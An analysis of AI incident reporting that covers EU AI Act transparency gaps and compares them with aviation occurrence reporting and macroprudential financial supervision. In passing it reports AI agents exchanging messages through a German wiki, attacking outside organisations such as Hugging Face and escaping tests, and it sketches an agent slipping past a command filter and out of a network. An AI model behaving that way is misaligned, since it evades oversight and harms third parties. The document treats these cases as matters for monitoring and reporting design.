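Article 52(6), as given on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. The provision sets no deadline for the first list and doesn't specify what an entry must contain.

The Commission does not seem to have published the list of models by late November 2026. When it announced the start of enforcement on 31 July, it published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed its code on labelling AI-generated content, and linked to guidelines, codes and a template, but not to a list of models. In August 2025, the Commission had published the names of the Code of Practice's signatories, as Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) noted in *European Commission publishes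 full list of AI companies* (2025), but that list names only the companies and not their models.

Secondary sources claim that the Commission designated particular models in May 2026, but the Commission is not known to have confirmed this, and its July announcement mentions no designations. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designating models. The Commission could still have designated models using the criteria already in Annex XIII of the Act. But it would rarely need to designate the best-known models, which belong to the systemic-risk class without any decision.

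The office should have had most of the material for a list. The European Commission described notification as one of the more straightforward duties and expected developers to notify their models without further delay. Two features of the rules may make the list harder to write than it sounds:

- *Timing.* Developers may have to notify a model months before its release, and listing it then would tell competitors about an unannounced training run.
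- *What counts as one model.* Because the Commission counts all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, an entry could reveal how a company trains. If Tessel, the invented developer from earlier examples, sold three assistants under different names and the list gave them one entry, competitors would learn that Tessel had not done a new large run for any of them.

Both are reasons to shorten an entry or delay it until the product is released. They don't justify having no list, since an entry with a company's name and one released product would reveal little that competitors couldn't guess.

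Such a list would settle much of the uncertainty about whether Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba must send incident reports to the AI Office. Outsiders who found a capable model missing from it could ask why. They could also compare the number of incident reports with the number of models covered, since 12 reports a year from 15 models is a higher rate than 12 from 60. For this purpose, the Commission should keep removed models on the list with the date of removal. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and if the model were then deleted from the list, readers couldn't tell that it had ever been designated.

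Readers cannot see which models the Commission has classified as posing systemic risk, but they can study how it might classify them. In October 2025, its Joint Research Centre published work by outside experts on when a model might pose systemic risk (JRC, 2025).

### Summaries under the Code

Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories are to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories need not publish this summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed.

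The company makes the first judgment about what is necessary. If a signatory publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the commitment or decided that the commitment didn't apply. The commitment doesn't cover incident reports.

Some companies publish a good deal anyway. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Code, and system cards, which describe a model's safety tests and safeguards. SB 53 would require it to publish much of this. Because Europeans can also read what companies publish under SB 53, the Code's weaker rule matters most for signatories that SB 53 does not cover, which may include Mistral AI.

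### What spokespeople said about OpenAI

On 5 September 2026, OpenAI publicly confirmed the DseWiki incident, in which its agents used a German wiki to exchange messages. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission had received an incident report, was examining it and remained in close contact with the company, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, CNA reported. He did not disclose when the report arrived, what it contained or which measures OpenAI had proposed.

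The Next Web argues that the date is the most important omission, because the Act requires developers to report "without undue delay". It also points out that nobody has said which kind of incident OpenAI reported, and the Code's deadlines depend on the kind of incident. Suppose OpenAI had become aware of its models' involvement on 10 August and the office had received the report on 20 August. The report would have been five days late if it concerned a serious cybersecurity breach (due 15 August), but five days early if it concerned serious harm to property (due 25 August). The public could check whether a company reported on time if it knew the date of awareness, the date of filing and the type of incident, none of which would help anyone repeat what the agents did.

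Commission spokespeople have also disclosed when the Commission had not received a report, as one did to Euractiv in the RubyGems case. The Commission evidently doesn't treat whether a report exists as secret, at least when the incident is already in the news.

The Commission has also varied in whether it names companies. It did not name the companies that received its first information requests, but in October it openly sought information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. The difference may be justified, since both companies had already admitted that their models attacked others. But outsiders can't predict which facts the Commission will release next time.

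The larger weakness of this kind of disclosure is that journalists can ask only about incidents they have heard of. Virkkunen has acknowledged that the Commission learned of some cases from the press, so a spokesperson's answers about those cases partly repeat what journalists had already found. Journalists would probably never ask about an incident that a developer reported in confidence and that left no trace on a public website. The answers also can't be added up to estimate how many reports the office has received, because nobody knows how many cases journalists didn't ask about.

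### The reasons for silence

Open investigations are the most convincing reason not to publish. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to Euronews. If the Commission had published the reports with its own comments, the companies' lawyers could have argued that it had judged the case before hearing their defence. A report might also describe a weakness that the developer hadn't yet fixed. These reasons matter less once the investigation ends and the weakness is fixed, and they don't apply to developers that aren't under investigation.

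Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, protects trade secrets and investigations, but it would be hard to argue that either protection covers the number of reports received in a year. EU citizens and residents can also request documents from the Commission under its general rules on public access. The Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for a full incident report would probably fail or produce a heavily redacted copy, but a request for the number of reports might have a better chance if the office had already recorded it.

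The third reason is that companies may write less in their reports if they expect the public to read them. The Commission's assurance that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing won't stop shareholders, customers or an injured person's lawyer from using a published report against the company. This is a strong argument against publishing full reports under companies' names, but a much weaker one against publishing totals, because a report adds one to the count whether it is frank or evasive.

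One argument for publication is that it would help companies understand the law. To decide whether a reported event is a serious incident, the AI Office has to interpret the Act's vague definition, and at present only the company involved may learn the result. If the office published a short description of the facts and its decision, without the company's name, other developers could learn how it interprets the definition.

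The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems supports part of the case for publication by listing transparency and public trust among the purposes of incident reporting. That guidance doesn't cover Article 55, but the reasoning fits general-purpose models at least as well, and reports do little for public trust if nobody outside can see them. Publication would also let the European Parliament judge how well the AI Office supervises developers, which it can't easily do from a few remarks at press briefings.

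### What the office could release without names

The office could publish a short bulletin twice a year, covering reports that are at least six months old. It could include:

- the number of initial reports, by type of harm;
- the share that arrived within the Code's deadlines;
- how many incidents the developer found itself, and how many it learned about from customers, researchers or the press;
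- the number of filings that the office judged not to qualify, with a sentence on why;
- causes that it found at two or more developers;
- the numbers of models notified and of Model Reports received.

The third item might be the most revealing. If outsiders had discovered nine of 14 incidents first, readers would have good evidence that developers' monitoring was poor, without learning anything about a particular company. The fourth item would gradually clarify the definition. The template for incident reports is public, so readers could look up what developers had to enter in the fields used to calculate most of the totals.

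Because there are so few developers, the office would have to merge or hide small numbers, as Cal OES will in its yearly report. The office may have somewhat more data than Cal OES, because the EU's compute threshold is lower and its definition of a reportable incident is wider. It could also publish one total for whistleblowers' tips and another for complaints from companies that build on others' models. The Commission has promised to treat these tips and complaints confidentially, but the totals would not identify anyone unless the numbers were tiny.

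| Material | Who files | Who sees it in full | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: model notification | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | A list of models, once the Commission publishes it |
| EU: safety framework and Model Report | Signatories of the Code | AI Office | Shortened versions, where the Code requires them |
| EU: serious-incident report | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No required output |
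| EU: whistleblower report | People who work with developers | AI Office | No required output |
| California: critical safety incident report | Frontier developers | Cal OES, and officials with whom the state shares it | A yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |
| California: internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES staff who need to know | No required output |
| California: safety framework and transparency report | None with Cal OES, since developers publish them | The developer | The published version, with any redactions |
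| California: whistleblower report | Developers' employees | Attorney General, and officials with whom the state shares it | A yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |

The AI Office receives more information about each incident than Cal OES does, but its duty to publish that information is narrower. If a model injured people in both the EU and California, Europeans might first see the incident officially counted in Cal OES's report to the California Legislature.

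## How aviation authorities pool occurrence reports

European aviation authorities already publish totals much like those the AI Office could release without naming anyone. The totals draw on several hundred thousand reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt. Advocates of better AI incident reporting often cite aviation as the model, and parts of it would transfer well. Other parts depend on features that frontier AI lacks, such as hundreds of operators and an agreed measure of activity, the number of flights.

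### One occurrence under the EU's rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed", which includes near misses. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only events that have already led to harm.

Suppose that on Monday 3 May 2027 an airliner with 170 people on board approaches Porto at night, in cloud. The controller reads out an air pressure of 1,019 hectopascals when the true figure is 1,009. Altimeters calculate height from air pressure, and near the ground an error of one hectopascal changes the reading by about 28 feet, so the crew's instruments show the aircraft about 280 feet higher than it is. A terrain warning sounds, the captain climbs, and the second approach is uneventful.

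| Step | Deadline in the Regulation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The captain reports to her airline | 72 hours after becoming aware | She files on 4 May |
| The airline reports to the national authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | By 7 May |
| The airline sends its first analysis, if it finds a safety risk | 30 days after the captain's report | By 3 June |
| The authority copies the report to the European Central Repository | 30 days after entering it in the national database | By 13 June, if it enters the report on 14 May |
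| The airline sends its final analysis, where required | In principle, three months after the captain's report | By 4 August |

The Regulation places the first duty to report on individuals, including pilots, people who design or maintain aircraft, air traffic staff, and ground crew who fuel, load or de-ice aircraft. A controller who makes a mistake during an aircraft's approach must therefore report it through his own employer once he realises, even if the pilot also reports it. The authority may then receive accounts of the same approach from two independent organisations and can check one against the other. Neither AI law requires individual engineers to report anything, so the developer's account may be the only one that officials receive.

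All the databases must use compatible formats and a shared vocabulary from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body. Each report also needs a risk score, which the authority reviews and can change. The *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explains how the European Risk Classification Scheme produces the score. An analyst works out the worst likely accident the event could have become and gives it a letter. The analyst then judges how close the event came to that accident by looking at which safety barriers held, and adds a digit from 0 to 9, with low digits for the closest calls. At Porto, the worst likely accident would have been a collision with the ground that killed most of the 170 people, which gets the highest letter, X. Little besides the terrain warning and the captain's reaction prevented it, so the event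 might score X3.

The European Central Repository holds the reports from all the national databases. Aviation regulators and accident investigators anywhere in the EU can read it online. Airlines and manufacturers can't browse it, but they can request information from it. They normally receive information about other companies' operations only in aggregated or anonymised form.

The Regulation defines two levels of anonymity. "Disidentified" information omits only personal data, such as names and addresses. "Anonymisation" also removes the organisation's name and any detail that could let a reader infer who was involved. SB 53 uses the term "anonymized" but does not define it.

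### From reports to a shared hazard

The Commission, EASA and the national authorities analyse the repository together, through a network of aviation safety analysts. According to *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026), these analysts and EASA's own experts look for EU-level "safety issues", which must affect more than one product type, infrastructure, organisation, authority or member state. One wrong pressure reading at Porto would not qualify, but if analysts found thirty similar errors at airports in nine countries, they could propose that controllers' screens flag any reading that disagrees with the local weather station.

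In aviation, a defect confined to one product goes to the people who can issue an order about that product, and the system-wide process handles the remaining issues. This is almost the reverse of the rule for the AI Act's scientific panel, whose qualified alerts each refer to one model. Poralla adds that an issue shouldn't be so broad that nobody could reduce it in a reasonable time. One issue that met the criteria is "inadequate management of repetitive defects."

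EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* sets out the main risks and the measures against them, so findings can lead to action through the plan. Each member state must also publish a yearly safety review with anonymised totals, trends and the action it has taken. Cal OES doesn't have to include action taken in its yearly report, though this would help legislators know whether anyone had responded to the incidents.

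This process is slow. EASA's *ASR 2026* (2026), which reviews flying in 2025, came out on 26 October 2026. The lists of safety issues also go out of date, even though airports change much less in five years than AI agents do. Most of the issues for airports and ground handling date from before 2021, and EASA has to refine or remove those that no longer fit the criteria it tightened in 2025.

### Why the totals are not accident rates

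The repository gained about 690,000 records in 2023 and 2024 together, or roughly 945 a day. The number of reports it received per 1,000 take-offs and landings at the airports EASA counts rose from 15 in 2016 to 35 in 2024.

The reporting rate more than doubled in eight years as people got used to reporting under the Regulation, which had only just come into force at the start of that period. Flying did not become more than twice as dangerous. EASA monitors the number of reports as an indicator of changes in safety culture, so a rise can be a good sign. The pandemic also distorted the rate, which jumped from 20 to 30 between 2019 and 2020 because flights fell much further than reports. Some of the jump may have reflected a real increase in risk, since pilots were out of practice, but the rate alone can't show how much.

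Accidents can be measured as a proper rate. ICAO counted 25 accidents to larger scheduled aircraft in its European region in 2025, one of them fatal. The rate was 2.70 per million departures, up from 2.46 the year before. Even this rate needs careful interpretation, because chance alone would move a count of 25 by about five, or 20%, from year to year.

Near misses are useful to count partly because there are so many of them. With 2,500 events instead of 25, chance variation shrinks to about 2%, so a real change of 10% would be noticeable. But people report nearly every airliner crash and only some near misses, so a change in their willingness to report can also shift the near-miss count by 10%. Aviation authorities use near-miss counts alongside accident counts, which are less affected by reporting habits but too small to be precise. An AI regulator with few incidents would face the same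 choice between the two measures.

Many records are also incomplete. The risk classification scheme has been mandatory since January 2023, but EASA found that 41% of the 2023–2024 records had no score and another 13% were marked "pending". One member state, which EASA doesn't name, was responsible for 83,512 of the 87,391 pending records. Only 28% of all records had both a score and the type of accident that the event might have become. An analysis of European risks based on that 28% would contain little information about any country that left the fields blank.

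Some scores also contradict the rest of the record. Around one in five of the accidents and serious incidents that had a score were scored as low-risk, which should not happen. Airlines and other aircraft operators sent 33% of reports in 2016 and 48% in 2024, while air traffic organisations' share fell to 15%. Ranking hazards by frequency would therefore give more weight to what pilots notice and less to what controllers notice, even if the hazards themselves had not changed.

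A common form may not be enough to make AI developers' reports comparable. European aviation has a legal duty to classify occurrences, shared software, training for the officials who enter the data, and an agency that inspects national authorities, yet after two years fewer than half the records had a usable score. The AI Office would have an easier time with 60 reports than EASA has with 690,000, because one person could call every developer that left a field blank.

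### NASA's reporting system and the airlines' pool

The United States set up its best-known reporting system after a crash that another airline could have helped to prevent. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no routine way for the warning to reach TWA's.

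The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first tried collecting occurrence reports itself. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and has received more than two million.

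NASA's analysts read each report and may call the person who sent it. They then remove the identifying details and return the slip with the sender's name as proof of filing. The report can then go into a searchable public database, and NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to organisations that can fix them.

FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish people, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will normally waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person filed a report within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore benefits from reporting it quickly. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns users that the reports can't show how common a problem is.

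Occurrence reports depend on somebody noticing a problem, but the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry began in 2007, also collects data that aircraft record automatically. More than 40 airlines, which together fly nearly all US commercial airline traffic, contribute flight data and employees' safety reports. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, holds the data and removes identities. The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data for enforcement. An airline can compare its own figures with the industry's without seeing any single competitor's.

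One of the programme's early studies looked at terrain warnings in northern California. A single airline might have had a handful in a year and attributed each to its own crew or equipment. When analysts combined several airlines' data, they found that the warnings clustered in the same places near high ground, on routes where crews were following air traffic control's instructions. The hazard came from the design of the airspace, which no airline controlled, and the FAA changed procedures there. The faulty test environment behind the AI breaches of 2026 was a similar problem, since each developer saw only its own part.

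### Proposals to copy aviation

Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) argued that aviation and other mature industries learn from a collective memory of failures that AI lacked. It introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news coverage. Kris Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) objected that press reports arrive after the harm, and proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting near misses, using aviation as a guide. GovAI's 2026 proposals would put much of this into law.

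Some of the arguments against wider reporting also apply to these proposals. Reason Foundation's worry that routine filings will bury the useful ones fits a database that gains 945 records a day and has many blank fields. Open models may also have no developer able to report, whereas the authorities can always find an airliner's operator.

The comparison is also a little off because AI developers resemble aircraft manufacturers more than airlines, though its supporters could use this difference to their advantage. The businesses that run agents in hospitals, banks and warehouses are more like airlines, and they see most of what goes wrong in use. Aviation authorities collect reports from both manufacturers and airlines, so they can recognize a fault that appears once at each of five airlines as a fault in the aircraft. The AI duties described here fall almost entirely on developers. If 300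 companies that use one developer's model had to report its failures, officials would have enough reports to search for patterns, and the way the developer's lawyers interpreted the definition would matter less.

More reporters would also make anonymity easier. EASA counted 623 licensed operators of commercial aeroplanes in 2024, so readers who learn that an airline reported a wrong pressure reading can't easily tell which airline it was. If they learn that a frontier AI developer reported a theft of model weights, they have perhaps eight companies to consider.

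### Counting exposure

Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the departure or the flight hour. When Anthropic reviewed its security tests, it found about one attack per 23,500 runs, which is already a rate of the kind ICAO publishes. But it is difficult to decide what to count, because one run might last ten minutes and another three days.

Suppose two developers each complete 10,000 test runs:

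| | Incidents | Length of a run | Per 10,000 runs | Per 10,000 agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessel | 3 | 1 hour | 3 | 3 |
| Orrin | 6 | 5 hours | 6 | 1.2 |

Orrin looks twice as dangerous by the first measure and less than half as dangerous by the second. Aviation has a milder form of this problem. A long-haul airline looks safer per flight hour than per departure because much of the risk comes at take-off and landing, but safety experts know this and can choose the measure that suits the question. Nobody yet knows whether an AI agent is more likely to go wrong in its first minute or its fiftieth hour.

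Agent-hours may also not be comparable from one year to the next. Aircraft change slowly enough that an hour of flying in 2026 is reasonably similar to one in 2016, but an hour of an agent's work in 2026 might include breaking into a network, which earlier models could barely attempt. A rising rate of incidents per hour could therefore reflect more capable agents, harder tasks or worse safeguards.

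Even so, a poor denominator is better than none. If each developer told the AI Office how many hours its agents had run with internet access, in testing and in use, officials could at least see whether a company with few incidents also had little activity. The figures would be most useful for comparing a single company's results over a short period, because its counting method is least likely to have changed.

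### Which near misses to report

Aviation authorities can often measure a near miss in feet. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is an attempt that a safeguard stopped, and a developer may see thousands of those in a day. Developers could narrow these down by borrowing the aviation scheme's second step, which is to assess how many barriers were left. Suppose a developer has four barriers: the agent's training, a filter on its commands, a closed network, and a person watching the logs. The developer would not report an agent that the command filter stopped, but would report one that got through the filter and out of the network and was stopped only because an engineer happened to be looking. Two developers with different safeguards could both apply a rule such as "report it if only one barrier was left", though a company could make its record look better by describing one safeguard as two.

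The first step, judging the worst likely outcome, is much harder to apply to AI. It is easy to predict what happens when an airliner hits a hillside. If an AI agent ran uncontrolled on the internet for six hours, one analyst might take the worst likely outcome to be a damaged website, and another a crippled hospital network. An AI scheme could record the barriers now and add the severity letter once there was more experience to base it on.

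### Who gets protection

Aviation's protections are mainly for people. Subject to national criminal law, the European Union's regulation bars governments from bringing proceedings over inadvertent violations that they learn of only through a report. This protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or extreme carelessness. The authorities may not use the information to attribute blame or liability. Under the regulation's preamble, governments should also not prosecute officials who analysed a report sensibly but proved wrong in hindsight. Similar protection might benefit an AI Office analyst who had received the first of four related reports and not acted on it.

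The AI Office, by contrast, can investigate a developer for what its own report reveals. A European aviation regulator can also be the body that collects reports, so this arrangement can work, but aviation rules restrict what the regulator may do with the reports. The American solution would be to send near-miss reports to a body with no power to fine anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such power and already has the trust of several developers, though it has no formal role under either the EU AI Act or SB 53.

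Protecting companies is more controversial than protecting pilots, because a pilot who reports her own mistake risks her career, while a developer worth a trillion dollars can afford a fine. Victims would also object to any rule that kept evidence from them. NASA's system excludes accidents and crimes from its protection, and a similar exclusion for AI would answer much of the objection. A developer could report a near miss without fear that the report itself would be used to fine it, but it would not be protected if its agents had broken into someone else's systems.

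The same line would let developers try something like ASIAS. AI suits such a system better than aviation does in one respect, because agents' actions can be logged in full and software can search the logs for attempts to reach a forbidden address, without waiting for an engineer to notice and report them. The obstacle is commercial, since the logs would reveal how a company tests and trains its models. Airlines are also rivals, but they accepted a neutral host and an agreement about what the regulator could do with the data. They also had a reason to cooperate, since news of one airline's crash tends to make passengers worry about all airlines.

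## How financial supervisors look at the system as well as the firm

Aviation authorities learn mainly from events, including those in which nobody was hurt. Financial supervisors also try to find weaknesses common to several banks before those weaknesses cause problems. They began doing this systematically only after decades of checking banks one at a time. Like the AI Office, they deal with large, competing companies that guard their secrets.

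### Two kinds of supervision

Crockett (2000), then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, distinguished two aims of financial supervision in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*. Microprudential supervision tries to stop individual institutions from failing, mainly to protect their depositors. Macroprudential supervision tries to limit the damage to the economy when large parts of the financial system fail together. Crockett compared the system to an investor's portfolio. A macroprudential supervisor cares about the loss on the whole portfolio, while a microprudential supervisor looks at each holding separately and gives them all equal attention.

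The two aims call for different evidence. A supervisor of individual banks tends to compare each bank with its peers, but Crockett warned that this assumes the average is right. If every bank has lent too much to property developers, none looks unusual. An official who compared each AI developer's monitoring with the industry norm would face the same problem if that norm was poor.

In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, Borio (2003) argued that the most damaging crises come more from many banks' exposure to the same risk than from one bank's failure spreading to others. He also observed that measured risk tends to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when the actual danger is greatest. Similarly, a year with few AI incident reports could mislead officials if developers were all coming to depend on the same untested software.

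These warnings did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007–09. The *de Larosière report* (2009), by a group of experts advising the European Commission, concluded that European supervisors had focused too much on individual firms. People had noticed several of the dangers, but there was no mechanism for acting on their concerns. Supervisors had also been slow to tell each other frankly about weak banks in their own countries.

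### Two banks that pass alone and fail together

Suppose two banks each have €100 million in assets, including €40 million in the same property bonds. Each owes €92 million, which leaves €8 million of capital to absorb losses. The supervisor tests whether each bank would survive a 15% fall in the bonds' price. After such a fall, a bank would sell half its bonds to reduce its risk, so the supervisor also assumes that the sale pushes the price down by another 4% of its original level.

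| | One bank sells | Both banks sell |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 15% + 4% = 19% | 15% + 8% = 23% |
| Each bank's loss | €7.6 million | €9.2 million |
| Each bank's remaining capital | €0.4 million | −€1.2 million |

Each bank passes its own test, which assumes that it is the only one selling. When the price falls, both banks sell and fail. Neither has lent to the other, so a supervisor who looked only for debts between them would have found no connection.

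Adding up the test results would not help either, since the two banks would appear to have €0.8 million of capital left between them. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) criticised the financial indicators of the time for a similar reason, calling them "micro data grossed up". They gave totals but did not show how the risks might interact. To find the problem, the supervisor has to see that both banks hold the same bonds and recalculate the price with both selling.

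### The bodies that watch the whole system

*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to oversee the financial system as a whole. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and its voting members include the governors of national central banks, the heads of three EU financial authorities and a representative of the Commission. The ESRB analyses information, warns of significant risks, recommends remedies and monitors the response, but it does not supervise banks itself. It can issue a confidential warning by simple majority, but needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation or publish a warning.

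ESRB recommendations are not binding, but under Article 17, as reproduced by Better Regulation, recipients must tell the ESRB, the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council what they have done in response, or justify doing nothing. The article doesn't impose this duty on recipients of warnings.

The ESRB issued a warning about AI in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) was mainly about attackers using advanced models, rather than agents escaping from tests. It described how financial firms depend on a few AI providers, which in turn depend on cloud companies and widely used software. In *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB said its board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated"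 in March to "severe" in June. An ESRB warning can concern a whole sector, whereas the AI Act's wording on qualified alerts refers to one model.

The United States has had a comparable body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), since 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators have votes. The council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress could threaten US financial stability. How it uses that power depends partly on who is in office. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the council tightened its approach to designating companies for this supervision in 2023 and proposed reversing part of the change in 2026.

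The council also has a separate data office, the Office of Financial Research, inside the Treasury. The office collects and standardises financial data for the regulators, and can subpoena data from financial companies. Its analysts don't have to split their time between this work and cases against particular banks, whereas an analyst in the AI Office's safety unit might also have to work on cases against particular AI developers. Because the office is separate, however, it has to persuade a regulator to act on any danger it identifies.

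### From firm data to a view of the system

In a common stress test, supervisors write one scenario, such as a recession in which house prices fall by 30%, and every large bank calculates its losses under it. This makes the results comparable. But a bank calculating alone will miss the effect of all the banks selling at once, as in the example of the two banks, so supervisors have to model that effect separately. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Towards an operational framework for financial stability*, cautioned that such tests could give policymakers a false sense of security.

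Maps of shared exposures are simpler. Each is a table with a row for each bank and a column for each asset or borrower. A row shows whether one bank has put too much into one asset, and a column shows whether many banks hold the same asset. An AI version could have a row for each developer and columns for cloud companies, test contractors and software libraries. With such a map, officials could have known which developers shared a test contractor before any of them reported a breach.

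Other methods estimate connections from market prices. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier devised CoVaR, which builds on "value at risk" (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed only with some small probability, such as 5%. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole system when a particular bank is in a given condition. The bank's contribution is the difference between two such figures:

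**ΔCoVaR = CoVaR(system, when the bank's loss equals its VaR) − CoVaR(system, when the bank's result is at its median)**

Suppose the system's value at risk is €40 billion in a week when one bank has a typical result and €65 billion in a week when that bank is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, €25 billion. A second bank might have larger losses but a ΔCoVaR of only €5 billion, because its bad weeks rarely coincide with other firms' bad weeks. A microprudential supervisor would worry more about the second bank, and a macroprudential supervisor more about the first.

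ΔCoVaR doesn't show whether the bank's distress causes the system's losses or both have a common cause. It also needs a lot of data. Taking the worst 5% of weeks for one firm, and then the 5% of those that were worst for the system, leaves one week in 400, or one in nearly eight years. Economists can use statistical models to get more information from long records of share prices, but there is no similar record for AI incidents.

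All these methods require analysts to know when two records refer to the same company or transaction. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms had dealt with which parts of the group. Governments then backed the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each company. Derivatives contracts also have transaction identifiers, which both sides are supposed to use when they report the same contract.

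### Two reports of one contract

Since February 2014, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) has required both sides of a derivatives contract to report it to a trade repository, a company that stores such records for regulators. The two reports should let officials check each side's account against the other's and see which side would lose money if the other failed. But the two sides had to agree on an identifier for the contract, and they often sent different ones or filled in other fields differently.

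Suppose Bank A and Bank B agree a €50 million contract. They report it under different reference numbers, and Bank B gives the amount as $55 million. If the repositories can't pair the records, a regulator who adds them up will count two contracts totalling about €100 million and may not notice that the banks have dealt with each other.

Such errors were common for years. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises the repositories, found that nearly half of the open derivatives in their records remained unpaired in 2020, six years after reporting began. Regulators had tens of millions of records and the legal power to demand them, but for many contracts they could not match the two sides' reports.

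EMIR at least made the problem visible, because an unpaired record is a sign that something is wrong. Under the AI laws, no second report would reveal that a developer had left out a contractor. The AI Office could borrow one inexpensive part of the financial system, the Legal Entity Identifier, which any company can get. If developers gave this code for every supplier involved in an incident, an analyst could search for a supplier across all the reports, even if one developer used its trading name and another its registered name.

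### Applying the model to AI

Mehta, of MATS Research, has proposed a macroprudential system for the models that AI companies use internally. A government coordinator would receive reports from developers, outside testers and researchers, and pass them to expert groups with plans ready for each type of threat. In the EU, the AI Office would be the coordinator. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards also draw on finance, climate change and cybersecurity to study systemic risk from AI.

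Under Mehta's plan, the AI Office would look for links between developers, including shared base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites and software tools, and staff who move between companies. If the same kind of jailbreak worked on two developers' systems within one reporting period, for example, the office would investigate. It would also run exercises, such as a simulated attack on a supplier of training software, and measure how quickly the response began.

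Mehta's exercises test the response to an emergency. He does not propose putting one scenario to every developer, as bank supervisors do, but the AI Office could add this. Suppose Tessel and Orrin, two of the invented developers from earlier examples, each run agents that book appointments for 30,000 medical practices. Each plans to move its customers to Brask's model if it has to shut its own down, but Brask has spare capacity for only 35,000 practices. Both companies could truthfully tell the office that they have a backup. But if the office asked both to plan for a flaw that disables their agents on the same day, and compared their answers, it would find that 25,000 practices would be left without one.

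The office could probably demand that developers answer a question about a failure that several models share, because the question is closely related to their duty to assess systemic risks. A company might still object to describing its emergency plans in detail. A short questionnaire would probably be enough for a first attempt.

### Capital has no counterpart in AI

Bank supervisors can add up capital and losses in euros, but AI has no agreed unit of risk. Mehta suggests "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how much of the world it can reach. He acknowledges that these would be estimates.

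Suppose one model has 2 × 10^26 operations of compute, an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.1. Multiplying these gives 10^25. Another model has 5 × 10^25 operations and scores of 0.8 and 0.5, which gives 2 × 10^25, so it looks twice as risky. If an official instead scores the first model's reach at 0.3, its result rises to 3 × 10^25 and it looks like the riskier of the two. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to argue for low scores.

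Banks have done much the same with their own risk models. Regulators responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets can't count for less than 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta wants developers to disclose both their own figure and one calculated under standard rules, so officials can see the gap. This would discourage manipulation, but the standard rules could still be wrong for everyone. Officials don't need a common unit for much of the work, because a map of shared suppliers needs only a yes or no in each cell.

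### Unknown links between developers

In the two-bank example, the cause of the joint failure is clear, since sales lower the price of an asset that both banks own. But nobody can yet calculate how a weakness in one AI model affects the chance of an incident at another developer. Courts would face the same difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that unless the law changes, developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms caused by interactions between several AI systems, because the cause is so hard to attribute.

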